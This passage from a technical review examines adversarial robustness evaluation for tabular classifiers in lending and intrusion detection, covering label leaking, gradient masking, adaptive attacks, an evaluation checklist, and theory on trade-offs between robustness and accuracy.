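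Niewzwaag and colleagues used 396,030 loans to train a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. They trained six versions of each model, one with standard training and five on data in which 20% of the rows were altered. Three of the five used a single attack each (FGSM, PGD or DeepFool), the fourth used random salt-and-pepper noise, and the fifth used a mixture of all four methods. The attacks could change only six features that an applicant might misstate.

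The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC, averaged over five test sets of about 62,600 loans each:

| Training | Clean rows | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
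| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

After FGSM training, the transformer scored 0.980 on attacked rows, well above its 0.901 on clean ones.

A worst-case attack can't improve the model's results. An applicant can always leave the form unchanged, so the perturbation set includes the unaltered row, and the lender can do no better in the worst case than on clean rows. Here the FGSM-trained transformer caught 68.4% of defaults on clean rows and 94.4% on attacked rows, so the attack made defaulters easier to catch and was not a worst-case attack.

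The anomaly disappears if a default counts as caught only when the model flags both the original row and the altered one. FGSM training appeared to raise the share of defaults caught under attack from 65.6% to 94.4%, but under this stricter count the second figure could be at most 68.4%.

### How an altered row can reveal its label

The undefended transformer recognised 84.0% of repaid loans with or without a gradient attack, and the FGSM-trained one recognised 88.6% in both cases. The gradient attacks seem to have altered only the defaulters, pushing them towards "paid". If the training rows followed the same pattern, the alteration itself became a sign of default, which may be what went wrong.

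Suppose scaled incomes range from 0.02 to 0.06 among both defaulters and borrowers who repay, so income does not help predict repayment. An attack adds 0.1 to every defaulter's income and leaves the other rows unchanged. A model trained on these rows can learn to refuse anyone with an income above 0.09. It then catches every attacked defaulter, but it misses an applicant who adds only 0.02 and refuses an honest applicant with an unusually high income.

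Niewzwaag and colleagues give a similar explanation. They write that the fixed change of 0.1 creates a "partial structural shift" that the trained model learns to recognise, which makes altered defaulters easier to separate. They do not say that the label leaks into the row, so the leak is an inference. The scaling makes it more plausible, because a change of 0.1 may be far larger than the income differences between most borrowers.

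Misstatement could be a real warning sign in practice, but not a perfect one, because people apply before anyone knows whether they will default, and some who would repay also exaggerate their income.

The logistic regression results point to a further problem. After FGSM training, this model caught 71.0% of defaults on clean rows and 86.8% under FGSM. An attack using the model's own weights could only have lowered each defaulter's risk score, as in the three-feature loan model, so the share caught could not have risen. Most likely, the attack used the undefended model's weights, and every version was tested on the same altered rows. If so, the grid measures resistance to an attack built for the undefended model, and a new attack aimed at the defended model could do much more damage.

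Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, described the same symptom in image classifiers and called it label leaking. A network they trained on FGSM images was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% accurate on images attacked with FGSM. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, and Kurakin and colleagues believe the network learned to recognise these simple, predictable changes.

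In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps, presumably because the changes became less predictable. On the Lending Club data, however, it persisted under PGD with 40 steps, probably because FGSM and PGD pushed the same few features to the same limits. For logistic regression, the two attacks gave identical results.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the true one when generating the attack. That would not be enough for the loan data if only defaulters' rows were changed, so a lender could also make the same changes to repaid loans and count how many the model then refuses. Varying the size of the changes during training would help too, because Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on changes of a single size became robust only to that size. They therefore drew a new size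 at random for each image.

### Protection against other attacks

In the same grid, training on FGSM or PGD gave almost the same results under both attacks, which is unsurprising given how similar their altered rows were. This protection did not carry over to salt-and-pepper noise. Across the three kinds of model, AUC under this noise was 0.852 to 0.861 after FGSM or PGD training, compared with 0.855 to 0.864 after standard training.

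Training on salt-and-pepper noise helped against that noise, but not against deliberate manipulation. Under the DeepFool attack, the noise-trained transformer caught 46.7% of defaults, while the undefended one caught 50.5%.

Niewzwaag and colleagues regard the gains from DeepFool training as genuine because DeepFool makes small changes that vary in size. The evidence is less clear for logistic regression, whose AUC after DeepFool training was higher on FGSM rows (0.918) than on clean rows (0.901). This model may also have learned to recognise the direction of the changes.

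Mixed training is the most balanced choice for the transformer. The resulting model was the best or close to the best under every attack, and on clean rows it caught 75.0% of defaults, compared with 75.9% after standard training. A lender who doesn't know what kind of manipulation to expect has good reason to prefer mixed training to training on a single attack. However, the model's scores of 0.979 under FGSM and PGD are also far above its clean score, so they need the same caution. The mixture contained all four test attacks, so the results don't show how well the model would perform against a fifth. Leaving one attack out of the mixture and testing on it would give a first indication.

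Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from another lender, Prosper, with about 3,900 loans in each test set. Defaults were harder to predict there, and the undefended neural network had a clean AUC of only 0.698. An FGSM attack reduced this to 0.588. After FGSM training, the network again scored suspiciously higher on attacked rows (0.811) than on clean ones (0.705). The transformer's gap was much smaller, with 0.712 on attacked rows and 0.699 on clean ones. Training against gradient attacks again did not protect the models from salt-and-pepper noise, although the noise had done little damage to the undefended models.

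### Accuracy can rise while the model misses more defaults

FGSM training raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults the model caught on the same test rows fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. A second set of runs showed almost the same fall, from 75.8% to 68.8%. Clean accuracy alone would suggest that the model had gained robustness without any loss.

Both changes occurred because the FGSM-trained model labelled fewer loans as defaults, about 14,200 per test set, down from 17,400. It raised about 2,300 fewer false alarms and missed about 920 more defaults. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so it rose by 2.2 points. A lender would be worse off if a missed default cost more than about 2.5 times as much as a false alarm.

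AUC fell only from 0.905 to 0.901, so the model still ranked borrowers about as well as before. Most of the change probably came from where the usual cut-off of 0.5 fell in that ranking. Comparing models at the same false-alarm rate would show whether a model ranks cases less well or its scores have only shifted relative to the cut-off. It would also expose models that only appear robust, such as the TabNet phishing detector in *Tabular Bench*, which looked robust because it labelled most legitimate links as phishing.

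### Attacks that don't need gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so an attack that follows them fails to find damaging input changes that do exist. Training can cause gradient masking. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier against a one-step attack, its accuracy was 73.9% under that attack at their largest perturbation budget, but 1.5% under a multi-step version of it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gradient masking was the main source of the apparent robustness from one-step training.

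*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) connects masking with label leaking. It found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, even when the attack didn't use the true labels. After training on one-step attacks, an attack step meant to raise the loss can lower it instead. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reduced this problem by starting each training attack from a random point near the image.

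These results come from images, but they matter for tables because many tabular attacks were adapted from image methods, including 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

Boosted trees have useless gradients even without any defence, so the choice of attack matters a great deal. The table shows their accuracy in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* under ZOO, HopSkipJump and the random search Square Attack, in percent, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations:

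| Data | Clean | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98.1 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 36.2 |
| Network intrusion, UNSW-NB15 | 97.4 | 88.6 | 80.6 | 29.9 |
| Connected devices, NF-ToN-IoT | 99.8 | 97.3 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Encrypted traffic, HIKARI-2021 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.4 | 43.8 |

More computation didn't fix ZOO's gradient estimates. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries per row at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 didn't change the boosted trees' accuracy.

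A developer who relied on the ZOO attack would also have misjudged the defence. Retraining the phishing model on rows altered by Square Attack doubled its average accuracy under that attack but lowered its accuracy under ZOO from 97.7% to 92.8%.

HopSkipJump is a useful check because it wasn't used in the retraining. On UNSW-NB15, retrained boosted trees gained 7.5 points under Square Attack and 8.1 under HopSkipJump, which suggests a real improvement. A random forest gained 15.6 points under Square Attack and nothing under HopSkipJump. The forest's gain may be specific to Square Attack, although HopSkipJump had done much less damage to the forest before retraining.

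The attack's settings also need checking when the model is a neural network. Against a network trained on the same intrusion data, ten-step PGD left an average accuracy of 76.1% with steps of 0.01 and 67.9% with steps of 0.05. One-step FGSM left 71.3%, so PGD with the smaller steps was a weaker attack than FGSM. The study attributes this to the projection back into the budget, but a simpler explanation is that the steps were too small to use up the largest budget, as in the test of LARAR.

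Raising the budget exposed weak searches in *TabAttackBench*, and it can also expose masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked an image classifier with a budget large enough to turn any pixel black or white, which should have reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy under one multi-step attack was still 16%, a clear sign of masking. Accuracy above zero is less conclusive for tables, because immutable features may protect some rows at any budget.

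Niewzwaag and colleagues tried several budgets when choosing their attack strength, and let the attack change every feature. AUC under PGD fell as the budget grew, as it should if the attack works, from 0.83 at a budget of 0.05 to 0.07 at 0.4. The same test on the defended models would show whether a model trained on changes of 0.1 is vulnerable to changes of 0.03 or 0.05.

### Training and testing with the same generator

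A robustness gain can also be illusory when the same generator supplies both the training rows and the test attacks. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) trained neural networks to produce synthetic examples of three rare kinds of network attack: botnets, web attacks and infiltration. They added some of these rows to the training data and used others as test attacks. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

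Every model trained without synthetic rows scored zero on the generator's test rows. Most models trained with synthetic rows scored higher on the generator's test rows than on real attacks. For TabTransformer, F1 on botnet traffic was 0.59 on real rows and about 0.74 on generated ones. For one of the simpler networks, F1 on infiltration was more than four times as high on generated rows as on real ones, so it was at most 0.23 on real rows.

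The infiltration results show most clearly that the apparent robustness depended on having seen this generator's output before. The generator had only 29 real infiltration examples to learn from, and Basuki and Kurniasih rated its output for this class as bad, but the models still learned to recognise the generated rows. When Basuki and Kurniasih instead trained the models on real infiltration rows with added noise, TabTransformer scored zero on the generated infiltration rows.

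A decision tree trained with synthetic rows did slightly better on generated botnet traffic than on real botnet traffic. But when Basuki and Kurniasih added a little random noise to harmless traffic, its false alarm rate rose to 49.1%, compared with 11.1% for the tree trained without synthetic rows.

Basuki and Kurniasih suspect that the simpler network memorised the generator's signature, but they treat TabTransformer's smaller excess as evidence of real robustness, even though TabTransformer may have memorised the signature too. They recommend using an independent generator or a standard attack in future work. The synthetic rows improved TabTransformer's ordinary predictions, raising its average F1 across all classes from 0.83 to 0.87.

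### A separate label for altered rows

Some defences explicitly train the model to recognise manipulation. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained an intrusion detector to label traffic as normal, attack or adversarial, where adversarial means malicious traffic altered to avoid detection. The same eight attack methods generated the altered rows for training and testing. On average, the detector classified 3% of the altered test rows as normal.

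A second model was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight methods had produced each row, and almost perfect for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. Each method evidently leaves a distinctive pattern, and the detector may rely on these patterns to spot altered traffic. That would help against intruders who run the same software with the same settings, but it might not help against a new method.

The detector stopped seven of the methods completely, but 27% of the rows altered by ZOO still passed as normal, which the average does not show.

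Alatawi created all the altered rows by attacking a separate neural network, then tested the detector on them. No attack targeted the finished detector, and the changes didn't have to correspond to traffic that an intruder could send. Alatawi therefore limits the conclusions to transferred attacks made with the methods tested. Retraining the detector without one of these methods, then testing it on that method, would show how much of the protection depends on recognizing patterns left by attack methods seen in training.

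### Attacking the finished defence

An adaptive attack is designed around the whole defence. Against a detector with three labels, it would search for changes that make the detector output "normal" rather than "attack" or "adversarial". Against a loan model trained on changes of 0.1, it would try smaller changes and different combinations of features. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the lack of an adaptive attack as a flaw that can invalidate a claim of robustness.

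Sabre, a published defence, shows why reported robustness gains need checking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke it after correcting one line of code. Sabre's original evaluation included no adaptive or gradient-free attacks. It also reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which should have raised suspicion because the 100-step attack is normally stronger. The comparison with adversarial training was also unfair, because the evaluation reported 30% robust accuracy for adversarial training when the correct figure was above 90%.

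*AMDS* (2026) tested its defence against adaptive attacks. The defence is an intrusion detector that checks for disagreement between several models, uncertain predictions and unusual inputs. When the attacker knew its full design, the detector's accuracy was still 94.4%, and 4.2% of attacks succeeded. This is stronger evidence than a test with transferred attacks, but it covers only two adaptive variants, and another might succeed more often.

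### A short checklist

Several of these checks come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The others address the problems in the studies of loans and network traffic.

1. Run the attack again on the finished model, with every part of the defence switched on.
2. Count a row as correct only if the model gets the original and every altered version right.
3. Make the same changes to rows from the other class and check for extra false alarms.
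4. Include at least one gradient-free attack, and check that multi-step attacks do at least as much damage as one-step attacks.
5. Test budgets below and above the training budget. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows.
6. Keep at least one attack or generator out of training, and test with random noise as well.
7. Report each attack and each class separately, and compare models at the same false-alarm rate.

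## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and when it need not

A robustness gain that passes these checks may still reduce clean accuracy. Sometimes the data make this loss unavoidable, because the most informative features are also the easiest to manipulate. In other cases a model could be both accurate and robust, but training does not produce one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a classification problem in which no model can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. The two classes, 1 and −1, are equally common. One strong feature equals the label in 95% of rows and has the opposite sign in the rest. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero in one class and equally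 far below zero in the other.

Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. The sign of any one feature matches the class in only 62% of rows. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero and the sign of the average is correct in 99.87% of rows.

An attacker who can move every feature by 0.6, twice the mean, can shift the average from 0.3 to −0.3. Accuracy then falls to 0.13%. The same budget cannot reverse the strong feature, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The choice between the two models depends on the budget:

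| Change allowed per feature | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.1, the model with the weak features is still better on both measures.

Combining the features doesn't remove the conflict at a budget of 0.6. To get more than 95% of clean rows right, a model has to rely on the weak features in the exceptional rows where the strong feature is wrong. But the attack makes a normal row look exactly like an exception from the other class, and normal rows are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate. A model with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%.

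The construction suits images better than tables because it needs many weak features. With 25 weak features, their means would have to be 0.6 and −0.6 to give the same clean accuracy. The attack would then need a budget of 1.2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature too. The strong feature is safe only if there are at least 37 weak ones or the attacker cannot change it. A lender might well prevent the attacker from changing it by verifying that feature and accepting the others as stated.

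*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a 2018 paper, objects that this attack does not always produce proper adversarial examples. In its example, the strong feature of a class 1 row already has the wrong sign. Once the attack also reverses the weak feature, every feature in the row indicates class −1, so predicting −1 is reasonable. The objection matters more when the new values are true, as when an applicant loses a job, than when the applicant has falsified them, because a false statement does not change the applicant's ability to repay.

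*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simple transformers that, like tabular foundation models, learn from labelled rows in their context. It proves that, under some conditions, adversarial training with any perturbation budget above zero causes a loss of clean accuracy that even unlimited data cannot remove.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on weights

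Linear regression shows how the same training method can either reduce or increase ordinary error. The model predicts w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. As in the earlier example of a lender's loss, moving each feature by up to ε can increase the absolute error |y − w·x| by up to ε‖w‖₁, which gives

worst-case squared loss = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

In that example, the largest shift was $810. If the original error is $500, the attack raises it to $1,310, and the squared loss becomes almost seven times as large.

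Expanding the square and averaging over the training rows gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖₁².

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The other two grow with the weights, so adversarial training favours smaller ones. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compare adversarial training with the Lasso, a standard method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error. They used data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features and a measure of disease progression as the label. As they varied ε and λ, the two methods produced almost identical sets of weights, and both set some weights to exactly zero.

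Smaller weights can improve predictions on unaltered rows when the data are scarce or noisy, because standard training then fits large weights to chance patterns. The middle term also strengthens the penalty when labels are noisier, because the noise raises the mean absolute error. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a developer can therefore choose a suitable ε without knowing how noisy the labels are, whereas the right λ for the Lasso depends on the noise. When they predicted a wheat trait from genetic data, an ε based on this theory worked about as well as a Lasso tuned by cross-validation.

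If ε is too large, the best weights are all zero and the model ignores the features. If ε is small and there are more features than rows, adversarial training can still fit every training label exactly. For a single row with x = 1 and y = 1, the worst-case loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Setting w = 1 fits the label exactly but lets the prediction shift by up to ε, while w = 0 leaves an error of 1. The best choice is therefore w = 1 when ε is below 1 and w = 0 when it is above 1. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that larger problems have a similar threshold, below which adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest weights.

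### What remains with unlimited data

Once there are enough rows to estimate the weights accurately, shrinking them no longer helps ordinary predictions. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) proves that ordinary and worst-case error conflict even with unlimited data, for independent, normally distributed features, a truly linear relationship and an L2 budget. The true weights give the lowest ordinary error, and the best compromises multiply all of them by the same factor below 1.

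Their formulas also show how the cost grows. In this example, the true weights have an L2 norm of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 0.5:

| Weights reduced by | Ordinary squared error | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the weights by 10% lowers worst-case error by about 6% and raises ordinary error by 1%. But increasing the shrinkage from 20% to 50% lowers worst-case error by only another 5% and raises ordinary error by 20%.

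With limited data, whether adversarial training raises or lowers ordinary error depends on the number of rows per feature. Javanmard and colleagues found that small and moderate perturbation budgets reduced ordinary error when there were fewer rows than features. With ten rows per feature, ordinary error barely changed at first, then rose as the budget grew. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks trained on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images and reduced it with many. A linear model of the Lending Club data, with about 14,000 loans per feature, is well into the range where a developer should expect adversarial training to reduce clean accuracy.

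Part of that loss in accuracy comes from requiring the model to withstand the worst possible change to a row. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also studies probabilistic robustness, which lets a model fail on a small share of the possible changes. In linear regression with normally distributed features, the gap between this kind of robustness and ordinary performance vanishes as the number of features grows, while the worst-case gap does not. The weaker standard may be enough for rounding or measurement error, but an attacker can search for the few changes that still make the model fail.

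### Why separated classes need not cost accuracy

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of accuracy seen in practice is not inherent. They prove that if any two possible rows from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every row correctly, even after changes of up to r.

Their proof constructs the classifier. For two classes, its score is

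(distance to the nearest possible row of class −1 − distance to the nearest possible row of class 1) / 2r,

and the sign of the score gives the prediction. A row of class 1 is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its score is at least 1. Moving it by r changes each distance by at most r, which lowers the score by at most 1. The score therefore cannot become negative. A gap slightly wider than 2r also rules out a tie.

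The problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because normal distributions are unbounded and the classes overlap. Real image datasets usually meet it. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in L-infinity distance, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031.

Yang and colleagues therefore blame training, particularly poor performance on new data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under PGD, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped in several cases. On photographed house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy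 under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%.

That network was still 2.6 points less accurate on clean images than a standard network with dropout. The theorem guarantees that a good classifier exists but gives no way to find one from a limited sample. The classifier in the proof depends on the distance to every possible row of each class, and no training set contains all of those rows.

### Do tabular classes meet the condition?

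A year earlier, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) had written in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that most real datasets are not separated in this way. Their defence deletes the fewest training rows needed to leave the classes at least 2r apart, then trains a model on the rest.

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured how many rows this would remove from 13 tabular datasets. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and required only a tiny gap. The table shows seven of the results. The last column is half the gap, which is the largest budget that the separation theorem covers:

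| Dataset | Rows to delete | Remaining L-infinity gap | Budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| Diabetes | 0% | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| Bank marketing, some numerical features | 0% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Bank marketing, all yes-or-no features | 3% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Census income | 12% | 1 | 0.5 |
| FICO credit | 21% | 1 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 32% | 1 | 0.5 |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that separation is approximately correct for these datasets. The results support a more cautious reading, because the gap between classes depends heavily on how the features are encoded. The two bank datasets have the same number of customers and the same share of positive labels, but their gaps differ greatly. The one with numerical features needs no rows deleted to separate the classes, but its gap is too small to be useful. When all the features are yes-or-no, the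 gap is as wide as it can be, but some customers with identical features have different labels.

Rows with identical features but different labels also limit clean accuracy. No classifier could classify more than 79% of the rows correctly in the FICO data, or 68% in COMPAS. Moshkovitz and colleagues' best test accuracies were 72% and 67%. Much of the error therefore comes from overlap in the encoded data, which neither standard nor adversarial training can remove.

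The gap of 1 in the last four datasets is also less reassuring than it looks, because any two different rows of yes-or-no features are 1 apart. A perturbation budget below 0.5 only produces values that no real row has, and an attacker who can change a "no" to a "yes" can cross the whole gap.

A usable gap between classes in a sample does not prove that the underlying classes are separate. The diabetes rows are at least 0.11 apart, so some classifier is perfectly accurate on all 768 and robust to changes of 0.05. Yet the boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to withstand changes of that size, apparently on the same data and scale, did no better under attack than always predicting the majority class. With eight features and a few hundred patients, the rows can be far apart just because they are sparse, and a new patient may fall between them.

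These distances do not capture how immutable features can help. If two applicants differ in a feature that neither can change, no manipulation can make their rows identical, however similar they are otherwise. The requirement is only that the perturbation sets of rows from different classes do not overlap. A lender could check this by measuring distances only between rows with the same immutable values.

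Even where classes overlap, a flexible model may need to move its decision boundary only a little. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare robust classifiers with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible, and prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. This limits how far the boundary moves, but the number of extra errors also depends on how many rows lie near it. In the six-row tree example, the closest rows of the two classes were 0.2 apart and the budget was 0.3, so moving the threshold slightly misclassified one of the six rows.

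### Why exact fitting hurts under attack

Fitting the training labels exactly can reduce robustness in a different way, because the model also fits the noise in those labels. Peng and Yang (2026) study how this affects worst-case error in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*.

Earlier work had shown that a model can fit its training data exactly without necessarily slowing the rate at which ordinary error falls as the data grow. The model can follow a smooth curve almost everywhere and jump to each noisy label in a narrow spike around its training row. New rows seldom land in a spike, so ordinary error hardly changes, but an attacker can move a row into one.

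Peng and Yang's theorem makes four assumptions:

- The features are continuous, lie between 0 and 1, and cover that whole space fairly evenly.
- The true relationship between features and label is smooth.
- The noise in the labels is independent and normally distributed.
- The attacker can move a row anywhere within a fixed distance r.

Under these assumptions, exact fitting raises the best achievable worst-case error, whichever method is used. Up to a constant factor, the increase equals the largest squared label noise among the training rows within the attacker's reach of a new row, averaged over all possible new rows.

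More data can therefore increase the worst-case error of a model that fits its training labels exactly. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.05. The attacker can reach about 1% of the space, which contains about 3 of 300 training rows, or 300 of 30,000. The largest noise is typically about 1.3 standard deviations among 3 labels and about 3 among 300. With enough rows, a model that always predicted zero would have a lower worst-case error than the exact-fitting model.

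In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, the worst-case error of a smooth local regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121 when the training set grew from 80 to 300 rows. The worst-case error of a version that fit the training data exactly rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

More features weaken the effect by spreading the rows out. With seven features and the same budget, the attacker could reach only a ten-millionth of the space. A looser fit also helps, but only if it allows errors on the labels about as large as the largest noise values.

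The theorem describes the smooth relationship that is hardest for each method, so the loss of accuracy on a particular table may be smaller. It also covers only regression. Most real tables do not fit its assumptions because they contain categories, immutable features or unevenly spread values.

### Stopping training earlier

A neural network usually fits its training labels more closely the longer it trains, so stopping early is a simple way to avoid an exact fit. Peng and Yang tested this on 392 cars, predicting fuel economy from either weight and horsepower alone or all available features. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars, tested it on the other 92, and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits.

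With two features, the median ordinary error was lowest after 30 epochs, while the median worst-case error was lowest after 20. Training for much longer did far more damage under attack:

| Two-feature network | After 30 epochs | After 1,000 epochs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 0.595 | 0.681 | 14% |
| Worst-case squared error, budget 0.1 | 1.313 | 3.042 | 132% |

With all the features, both errors were lower and long training did less harm under attack, as the theory suggests. The exact stopping points come from one small regression dataset and may not carry over to others. The errors after 1,000 epochs also varied widely between splits. Most of the benefit probably comes from avoiding very long training, rather than from stopping at epoch 20 instead of 30.

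Adversarially trained networks can still need early stopping. Yang and colleagues (2020) cite earlier experiments in which these networks also overfitted, and early stopping was the only remedy tried that helped.

Developers often save the network from the epoch with the lowest ordinary validation error, which may come after robustness has peaked. It is safer to attack the validation rows every few epochs, record the error on both the clean and the attacked rows, and save the network when each error is lowest. This adds little computation compared with attacking every training batch, and it gives the developer two versions to compare.

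## Measuring the accuracy cost and deciding whether to pay it

A developer choosing between a standard model and a more robust one needs to know how much less accurate the robust one is on ordinary rows, and whether attacks are common enough to justify the difference. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, adversarial training is the most common defence in the tabular literature, used in 18 of the studies they reviewed, and its main weakness is the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The size of the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which rows a study counts.

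### The TabularBench comparison

The broadest measurements come from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *TabularBench*, the benchmark that also supplied the CutMix results. They looked for public datasets with real data, two classes and known relations between features, and found only five:

| Task | Rows | Features | Relations between features | Share in the critical class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
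| Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |
| Phishing links | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

They trained five kinds of neural network with and without adversarial training, using either the original rows alone or the original rows plus one of six kinds of added rows. The detailed results cover 270 models. The attack was CAA with an L2 budget of 0.5.

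The section on training neural networks has already given the figures for RLN and VIME. The next table adds the other three networks, again without added rows. Each cell gives the percentage for standard training, then for adversarial training:

| Data | Measure | TabTransformer | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Clean | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 96.0 → 0.2 |
| | Attacked | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
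| Loans | Clean | 69.5 → 73.9 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 67.4 → 0.0 |
| | Attacked | 7.9 → 70.3 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Phishing | Clean | 93.6 → 93.9 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 93.4 → 99.5 |
| | Attacked | 8.9 → 56.7 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 |
| Intensive care | Clean | 75.5 → 77.3 | 77.7 → 62.6 | 79.8 → 98.4 |
| | Attacked | 45.9 → 65.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

(For the undefended STG network on intensive-care data, the paper's main table gives 50.3% under attack, the same as VIME's figure. The detailed results give 63.8%, which is close to what Djilani and colleagues later measured.)

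In some of these results, adversarial training appears to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On the loans data, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and also raised its clean accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but their table shows that STG became less robust on both the loans and the intensive-care data.

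On the malware dataset, which the table omits, every network kept an accuracy of at least 92% under attack, with or without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks completely robust, but they also say the dataset is hard to attack because it has so many features. Part of the result may therefore be because the attack's search for adversarial examples was weak.

### What "clean accuracy" means in these results

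Both measures in the table are recall, the share of critical-class rows that the network classifies correctly. A network that labelled every link as phishing would score 100% on both.

The detailed results also give accuracy over all rows, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

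TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and missed cases. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1. Random guessing scores about 0, and a model that always predicts the same class scores 0 by convention.

TabNet's extreme values come from almost constant predictions. After adversarial training, it predicted repayment for every loan, so its MCC was 0 even though its accuracy over all rows was 79.9%. On the intensive-care data, it predicted death for about 98% of patients and was right about only 10.4% of them.

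However, TabNet's AUC on the botnet data was still 0.978. It ranked most botnet connections above harmless ones, but nearly all its scores fell on the same side of the cut-off. Simonetto and colleagues tuned their networks to maximise AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, so the tuning could not detect this failure. A developer might fix such a network by moving the cut-off, but would then have to measure its robustness again.

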